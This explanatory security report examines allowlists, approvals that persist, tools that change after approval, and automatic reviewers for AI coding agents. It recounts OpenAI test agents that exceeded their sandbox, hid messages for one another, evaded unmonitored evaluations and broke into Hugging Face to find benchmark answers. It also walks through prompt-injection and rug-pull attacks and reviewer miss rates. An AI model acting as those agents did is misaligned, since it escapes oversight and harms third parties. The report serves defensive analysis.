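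Approvals in NemoClaw also outlast the task that prompted them. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted site, NemoClaw blocks the request and asks the user. If the user approves, NemoClaw adds the site to the list and keeps it there, even after a restart, until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. A user who approves a large file-hosting service for one download leaves the whole service open to the agent for as long as that sandbox exists.

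### One permitted service at OpenAI

In all these cases, an outsider has to mislead the agent or slip it malicious code. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way out with no attacker involved.

OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes. Many of these had no internet access, but the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own network, and unlike those sandboxes, Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

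OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes two ways agents misused Artifactory. They left messages for one another in it, although they were supposed to work separately, and they made it send requests to the internet for them. The dates below come from that summary, except that of the June 27 alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on OpenAI's longer technical report.

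| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first note for other agents in Artifactory |
| May 26 | An agent reached the internet through Artifactory |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
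| July 8 | OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing; agents regained internet access |
| July 10–12 | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19 | An OpenAI alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

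The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, and some concluded that Hugging Face might have them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents using its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

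In early July the security team dealt with the problems it knew about. It blocked one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. But the sandboxes could still contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could still contact the internet. By July 8 the agents had found new ways to use it for messages and internet access.

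One reason was that the people leading the clean-up didn't understand the problem. Another team at OpenAI had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the messages in late May, but that information hadn't reached the people who responded in July.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a group of research computers and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

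Besides the opening in the network, the evaluations were in effect exempt from some of OpenAI's usual checks. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already running them on many of its largest training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

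OpenAI has since changed both. It is building more isolated sandboxes, and its new network controls should prevent anyone who takes over a single service from using it to reach the internet or other internal networks. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

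### Bad software or a bad exemption?

One could reasonably blame this incident on Artifactory's flaws rather than on OpenAI's decision to permit the service. The exemption looked narrow because it covered one service, on OpenAI's own network, for an ordinary purpose. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog credits OpenAI in Artifactory's release notes with finding eight separate flaws. If the software had been sound, the agents would presumably have stayed inside, and no administrator can check a service for flaws that nobody has discovered.

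But the flaws were so valuable to the agents because Artifactory could contact the whole internet, although it needed only a limited number of package registries. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that if an agent can take over a permitted service, the allowlist gives it access to everything that service can reach. If OpenAI had limited Artifactory's connections to those registries, the flaw that an agent used on May 26 would have given it access to far fewer sites.

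The failed clean-up supports the same conclusion. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the agents soon found others. Novee's researchers gave a similar warning about patching flaws in agent software one at a time. A limit on Artifactory's own connections would have applied to both known and unknown flaws. OpenAI would have needed to enforce it elsewhere on the network, because the agents had administrator access to Artifactory and might have been able to remove a limit set within it.

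Such a limit would not have closed every route. Public registries accept uploads, so the agents might still have sent data out through one. The agents also used a recently disclosed flaw in Linux to get from a sandbox into OpenAI's internal systems. GitLab's other recommendations include blocking administrative functions that a program downloading packages never needs, watching for unusual traffic, and treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

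The escape therefore depended on the flaws, but the exemption was broader than its purpose required, and OpenAI could have narrowed it without knowing about the flaws. The other cases are harder to blame on faulty software at the permitted site, because Hugging Face and GitHub were working as their owners intended when researchers showed how to get data out through them.

### What the list still achieves

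A domain allowlist blocks the simplest form of exfiltration, in which the agent sends data straight to the attacker's own server. PromptArmor considers a leak likely to fail if the agent can't reach any domain the attacker controls. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Tenet advises companies to deny outside connections by default, and that Tenet says this alone stops both an attacker's download and the leak that follows. Tenet's claim holds only if no permitted site can be used for the download or the leak, and the NemoClaw demonstrations used sites that many agents need.

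Even then, the attacker has fewer options and has to know or guess which sites are on the list. A well-known site can also remove stolen data or close the attacker's account, though possibly too late.

Blocked requests can also serve as a warning. When GitHub's firewall stops its coding agent from reaching a site, GitHub adds a note to the agent's proposed code changes, so whoever reviews the code learns that the agent tried. OpenAI lets its employees' Codex agents reach expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which gives someone a chance to notice an odd destination before any data leaves.

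Narrow entries preserve more of this protection than broad ones. Listing an exact storage address keeps an agent out of other customers' storage, and allowing only downloads stops it from publishing a package. Neither restriction checks whether the data in a permitted request should leave the sandbox. Users can't recall data once it has left, though they can often restore a file that an agent has damaged. Pearl suggests checking outgoing data at the edge of the sandbox by comparing it with what the user asked for.

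An organisation can also reduce what there is to steal. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder but can read the whole computer except certain blocked folders. A user who approves a code host under those settings gives the agent a possible way to send out files unrelated to the project. Anthropic's guide shows how to block reading of the user's home folder except for the project. NemoClaw keeps the passwords for its managed AI services outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests, so a hijacked agent can use those services but cannot leak their passwords.

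## What if the approved thing changes after it was approved?

An allowlist entry usually identifies a domain, file or tool by name. The person who added it trusted what the name referred to at the time. Later, the domain can get a new owner, someone can edit the file, or the tool can start behaving differently, without any change to the list. The Exchange exclusions stopped being justified because attackers changed their methods, but in the cases below, the approved thing itself changed.

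### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells customer-tracking software, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents to it. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a chain of weaknesses that could have let an outsider steal customer data through such an agent. Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10.

The attack began with a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from possible customers. As Martin explains in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025), an attacker could hide a prompt injection in an enquiry. When an employee later asked the agent about it, the agent would also follow the hidden instructions and look up customer data. It would then add an image to its answer, and the request for that image would carry the data to the attacker's server.

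Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have prevented this, because it limited the hosts that images could come from. But one of its 22 domain entries covered `my-salesforce-cms.com`, which had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5, according to the copy of its disclosure that Nytro posted as *ForcedLeak* (2025).

Salesforce had approved the domain by name, so the policy would have kept allowing it while it stayed on the list, whoever owned it. Someone reading the list would have had little reason to question a domain that looked like Salesforce's own. Noma doesn't say when the domain expired, so it's unclear how long it was available for an attacker to buy. Noma describes its own tests but no attacks by anyone else.

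Noma reported the problem on July 28, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the domain, and on September 8 it began blocking its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted URLs. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company as saying that this will ensure no malicious links are "called or generated through potential prompt injection". That promise is too strong, because the new list also consists of names, and someone still has to check who owns them. Roth and colleagues' study of popular websites also found expired domains on such lists.

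### Tools that change after the user accepts them

Many agents get extra abilities from tool servers, programs that offer tools for jobs such as searching a mailbox or looking up an invoice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to these servers. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C because one kind of connection works with many systems. The server sends the agent a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions to decide when and how to use the tools, so a description can work as an instruction to the agent.

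Cursor can start tool servers on the user's computer. A settings file in the project gives each server a name and the command that starts it. In versions before 1.3, Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared, but tied the approval only to the name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that someone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace its command. Cursor would then run the new command on the colleague's computer without asking, every time the colleague opened the project.

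The approval had no time limit, so this could have continued indefinitely. But the attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some other way to edit files on the victim's computer. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10. It also includes an assessment from August 4, 2025, in which CISA reported no known attacks using the flaw.

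Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, brought back the approval prompt. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the flaw, so users couldn't tell from them that the update was urgent.

This fix detects changes to the settings file, but a tool server can also change while its entry in that file stays the same. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, had warned about this in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* describes a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has accepted it.

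A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and one that Invariant controlled. Invariant's server offered a tool that supposedly fetched a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it sent a different description of the tool, which told the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages and attach the user's chat history. The agent didn't have to use the tool for the attack to work, because it had already read the description. Cursor, which ran the agent, still asked the user to confirm each message, but the stolen text was out of sight unless the user scrolled sideways.

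Here the user had approved the tool as first described. The changed description could stay in force until the user removed the server, and an attacker could avoid notice by activating it only briefly or only for certain people. Some agent programs showed users the description at the start but didn't tell them about later changes. Neither of Invariant's posts reports a vendor fix.

In June 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had seen such techniques used that year against a growing range of company agents, though it named no victims. In its example, a finance team approves an outside tool for checking suppliers' bank details. An update then adds an instruction to the tool's description for the agent to include a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices with each check. If the company's settings don't require a new approval, the changed description takes effect immediately. The agent stays within its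 permissions, and the data goes to a server already on the company's allowlist.

### Skills, extensions and folders in 2026

Users can also give agents skills, which are text files of instructions for particular jobs. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill as a test. The skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page, and AIR later changed the page's contents. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) independently traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, but the figure of 26,000 is AIR's own.

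Criminals have made similar changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. The security company Zenity Labs found that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although one person can account for many downloads.

Automatic updates can deliver a change before anyone reviews it. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a malicious version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the malicious version appeared under Anthropic's official account and that Cursor installs extension updates automatically unless the user changes that setting. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote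 access. Cursor says that at most 5,000 people were affected and that the attempt to set up remote access failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

In this case, users had in effect approved a publisher's name. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy of the extension that Anthropic had not built or published. By November 2, neither company had explained how that person got the access. Cursor removed the malicious versions, temporarily closed the marketplace, changed its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. Users who installed the next version still had to remove what the malicious one had left behind.

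The contents of a folder can change after the user has trusted it. Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once someone has worked there with Codex. In October, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The researchers didn't know how it got there, but noted that a website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. When they reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Forever argues that OpenAI has nothing to patch, since it is reasonable for an agent to trust its working folder and for a browser to save files to Downloads.

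### Approving the contents instead of the name

A guardrail can detect many of these changes with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file or other text. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can practically create another file with the same one. The agent stores the fingerprint of whatever the user approved, calculates it again before each use, and stops if the two don't match. This would have caught both the replaced command in Cursor and the changed description in Invariant's demonstration.

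A fingerprint covers only the text that went into it. AIR could change the instructions on its web page without changing the skill or its fingerprint. The fingerprint of a tool's description also doesn't cover the program behind it. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had descriptions that differed significantly from what their code did. Nor can a fingerprint show that the original version was safe.

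The agent also has to check that the code it receives matches the approved fingerprint. Some plugin marketplaces review one version of a plugin and record its fingerprint, so that users receive only what the reviewers saw. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the recorded version but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code. According to AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, no marketplace could fully fix this, so users had to update their agents.

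MCP doesn't yet require fingerprints. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal to make every server publish one for each tool. The proposal was still open on May 1, 2026, and the July revision of the standard didn't adopt it, judging by the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026). Agents can ask a server to notify them when its tools change, but a malicious server could withhold the notice.

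### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Which case it could have stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fingerprint before each use | Cursor's replaced command and Invariant's changed description | Legitimate updates also cause a mismatch |
| Stay on a fixed version | The malicious Claude Code extension | Security fixes arrive late |
| Ask again after any change | The same cases as a fingerprint, if the user notices the problem | More permission prompts |
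| Check who owns each domain | ForcedLeak | Repeated checks and renewal fees |

A fingerprint shows that something changed but not whether the change is harmful. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* notes that an ordinary version update sets off the same alarm as an attack. If a user has ten tool servers and each changes every two weeks, asking for approval after every change would produce about 260 prompts a year. A user who is used to approving nearly every prompt might also approve a malicious change.

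Asking only about important changes would mean fewer questions, but it's hard to tell which changes are important. A program can easily detect when a tool asks for a new input or contacts a different server. But MCProspero points out that rewording a tool's description can change how a model uses it, even if the inputs stay the same. An agent that ignored small wording changes could therefore miss the kind of attack that Invariant demonstrated. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's standing instructions. A company can assign someone to do that for its critical agents, but few individual users are likely to check so carefully.

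Fixed versions avoid most of these prompts because nothing changes until the user chooses to update, but the user also misses repairs. Automatic updates delivered the malicious extension in October, but in June they had also delivered Anthropic's fix for the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code. Waiting a day before installing updates would have protected people from the extension, which was available for only 11 hours, but would have left them exposed to the June flaw for another day. Old versions can also stop working. MCProspero describes agents that keep using old tool definitions after a server has changed, so that requests fail or users miss new features without realising it.

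Fingerprints and fixed versions don't suit an entry for a whole website, because its contents are supposed to change. Checking who owns the domain works better, and keeping an old domain registered costs very little compared with a leak. But a check shows only who owns the domain that day, and it can't detect a break-in at the site. Stricter lists also make work for administrators. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that when Salesforce began enforcing its trusted URLs, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Expiry dates for entries would at least prompt someone to recheck each domain.

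Fingerprints are the strongest of these remedies for files and plugins on a user's own computer, because the agent can check everything it is about to run. They work less well for remote tool servers, whose operators can change the program without changing anything the user can see. For these servers, Microsoft also recommends limiting the harm a changed tool could do by enabling only the tools an agent needs and requiring a person's approval before the agent shares data outside the company.

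## Can an automatic reviewer replace lists of exemptions?

A person's approval helps only if they read the request, but most users approve nearly every request. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews an agent's actions in the user's place. This could remove the main reason for exemptions, because a model doesn't tire of reviewing. But both companies' reviewers let many actions through without examining them, and people can still tell the reviewers what to permit.

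### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's deny, ask and allow rules still apply first, but attempts to change certain protected files go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.

Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because reviewing each one would slow down ordinary coding, and developers can inspect the changes later through version control.

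Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower second one.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also leaves out what the agent has read in files and web pages, because that text may contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that text and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without this material, the classifier may lack facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user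 never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented the name.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Which rules still skip the classifier

Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, including those for every shell command, for interpreters, and for running a package manager's scripts. If these rules stayed in force, they would approve the most dangerous commands before the classifier received them.

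Anthropic based the list of suspended rules on how people use Claude Code, and wrote that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Version 2.1.236 later corrected one omission. Until then, auto mode didn't suspend rules for Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell, so a rule that allowed the whole tool approved those commands without review.

In auto mode, narrow allow rules stay in force to save time on routine commands, but Anthropic acknowledges that such a rule can still approve a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. An optional setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands in this mode. Nearly all shell commands then go to the classifier, and each of these has to wait for a decision.

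### The first results and the problem of consent

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions: real actions by its employees' agents, real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help, and artificial attempts at exfiltration.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
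| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some actions that the first stage had correctly blocked. Anthropic accepted those errors because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to end.

The 17% figure is rough because it comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the miss rate may be higher on new ones. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

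In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might force-push, which can overwrite the project's history on the server. The request is related to the action but doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

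Agents' own behaviour depends heavily on what users say they consent to. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared matched scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had consented to. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. The similarity to Anthropic's 17% is a coincidence, because that figure measures the classifier and this one measures the agent.

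Under Anthropic's current guide, a user's message counts as consent only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. A message that says only "You can force-push" isn't enough. The standard is clear, but the classifier still has to decide whether a particular message meets it.

### Paid testers against the classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

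The testers refused 143 of these dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Letting either one refuse would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

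The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than the ambiguous cases it had missed earlier. Anthropic chose the comparison when it was about to make auto mode the default, and it didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

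These limits can't easily explain such a large gap, which also fits the 97% approval rate among real users. But the gap shows only that the classifier does better than inattentive review. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The software developer Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He asked for more independent confirmation.

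Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the experiment was. However, people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

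### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

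Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic used to make its improvements, so the results on the unseen attacks are better evidence that the changes generalise. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project without giving miss rates. It lists questions that developers of such reviewers still need to answer, including what counts as a user's authorisation and how much the reviewer should read.

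OpenAI answers the last of those questions differently. Its reviewer for Codex, Auto-review, normally reads both the agent's actions and their results. This gives it more facts but exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted. Auto-review examines only actions that need approval, mostly because they would go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that in a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. They also report that it missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions.

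Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times.

| Models | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The table is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. Claude models almost never followed the injected instructions even with permission checks off, so auto mode had very little to block. Codex had more attacks to stop, and attack success fell by more than two-thirds with its reviewer on. Its sandbox may account for part of that drop, because the runs without a reviewer also had no sandbox.

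The results also depend on the test conditions. Trajectory Labs used versions available on July 17, 2026, and its own browser tools, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one called "high". OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

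An attack could still work even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded, especially since those attempts repeated only 72 scenarios. On August 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a researcher named Rehberger demonstrated a successful attack on auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that variants of the attack worked in three or four out of five runs. Five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but these successes show that the risk isn't zero.

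### When the harm is outside the classifier's view

Independent researchers have found much higher failure rates for auto mode on harder tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, but other people have jobs with similar names. The rest involve deleting old code branches, restarting services and clearing stored files.

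The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 that went beyond the user's authorisation. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the project's record of jobs or stored files directly. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). In the formula from the start of this report, *e* is therefore 36% and *m* is 70%, and even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of the harmful actions.

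The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether the user authorised that particular target. Often it couldn't have checked, because it doesn't read the listings that show who owns each job.

AmPermBench is a stress test, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing its results with Anthropic's 17%. They placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, used simulated systems that kept their records in the project folder, and tested one agent model in April 2026. Most coding projects aren't set up this way, so the exemption for edits will usually matter less, though it could matter as much where project files control real servers or data. OpenAI's reviewer would have had the same gap, because it doesn't review edits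 inside the sandbox either.

A command that looks harmless can also run harmful code. `make clean` normally deletes files that a project can rebuild, but the project's settings decide what it deletes, which might include the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which the user asked for something routine and a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the commands. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

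Wu and colleagues then tried running each command in an isolated copy of the project, with the network off, before the reviewer decided whether to approve it. The reviewer reads a short report of what the command changed and which private files it read, and if the reviewer refuses the command, the changes are discarded. When this reviewer replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harm fell to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and 10.0% on the varied ones. The isolation added about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, not counting the reviewer's decision time.

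They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. They also tested their own alternative, and none of the tasks included an attacker trying to fool it. Still, both reviewers used the same models, so the difference in their results shows the value of knowing what a command does. Willison had raised a similar worry in August about a malicious package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run.

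### Why the miss rates can't be compared

These tests all measured some kind of failure in auto mode, but they used different cases and counted different things.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real overeager actions | The classifier allowed the action | 17% |
| Anthropic's artificial exfiltration attempts | The classifier allowed the action | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | The classifier allowed the command | 11% |
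| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | The classifier missed the attack | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs' prompt injections | The whole attack succeeded | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | An unauthorised action went ahead, reviewed or not | 81.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden damage | The task ended in harm | 62.7% |

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that reviewers progressed from 17% to 11% to 7%, or that auto mode misses four-fifths of what matters. The same classifier will have a lower rate on obvious dangers than on borderline cases. In the tests that measured final harm, the agent could also fail to carry out an attack or avoid the damage by itself. Judging which reviewer is better requires comparisons on the same cases, such as those between the testers and the classifier or between Wu and colleagues' reviewer and auto mode's.

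### Exemptions written in prose

Automatic reviewers rely on people to describe what an organisation considers normal. In Claude Code, these descriptions are written as ordinary sentences rather than patterns, and Anthropic advises administrators to write them as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. Some entries name the repositories, cloud storage and domains that the reviewer should trust. Others state exceptions to its block rules.

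The entries work in a fixed order. Hard blocks, which cover actions such as sending private data outside the organisation, always apply. Soft blocks cover destructive actions such as force-pushing, and can be overridden by a written exception or by a user who directly asks for the exact action. For example, if an administrator wrote that agents may delete anything in the test storage, the classifier would stop blocking those deletions.

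These entries are a new form of exemption, and they can build up in the same ways as older ones. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user has described no trusted systems, Claude Code offers to draft the entries. It bases the draft partly on the sites and storage that the agent used in recent sessions, so the draft may include some that the user no longer needs. The user must accept or discard the whole draft but can edit individual entries later. An accepted draft also contains a copy of the default descriptions of trusted systems, so later improvements to those defaults may not reach that user.

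Organisations don't have full control over the exceptions. A developer can add a personal exception that overrides one of the company's soft blocks, and Anthropic warns that the combined entries are not a hard policy boundary. Someone can also remove protections by accident, because a custom list of soft blocks that omits the marker `$defaults` replaces all the built-in ones, including those for force-pushes and production deployments. A downloaded project can't supply its own exceptions, though, because Anthropic ignores such entries in a project's own settings files.

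Users can create temporary exemptions by talking to the agent. An approval in conversation normally covers one action, but the user can extend it to later actions. Users can also set restrictions this way. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes as long as that message is visible to it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which may remove the message and the restriction with it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

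Codex's reviewer also follows a written policy, which organisations and users can customise. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises people who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for example by making one more folder writable, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

Some companies have already replaced much of their lists of approved commands with an automatic reviewer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. At Garner Health, a manager used to compile these lists by hand, but most of the engineers' work now runs in auto mode. Some teams there have adjusted the classifier's instructions to make it stricter or more permissive. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro still use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, and one at Gusto still checks each action on live systems himself. Anthropic selected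 these accounts from satisfied customers, but they suggest that the reviewer mostly replaces lists of permitted commands rather than firm prohibitions.

### Is prose easier to audit than a list?

Exemptions written in prose are easier to read than command patterns. A manager who has never used a command line can understand "agents may upload test reports to the company's report storage" and ask whether that is still true. A prose entry can also state its purpose and limits, whereas `python:*` doesn't show that someone only wanted to redraw charts. Prose can draw distinctions that a domain filter can't. When an organisation lists a service as trusted, Claude Code's classifier permits sending data there but doesn't treat the entry as permission to delete anything.

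Establishing what an entry permits is harder. Software can check whether a command matches a pattern and get the same answer every time, but nobody can calculate which actions a sentence covers. "Test storage" might include a folder that began as a test and now holds customers' files. Claude Code has a command that uses a model to point out ambiguous or redundant entries, but the result is only another model's opinion. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually names the rule it applied, but when an action passes the quick first stage, there is no written reasoning to show which exception mattered.

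An entry's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and the two models may interpret a borderline sentence differently. Trębacz and colleagues say this kind of reviewer trades determinism, the guarantee of the same answer every time, for flexibility.

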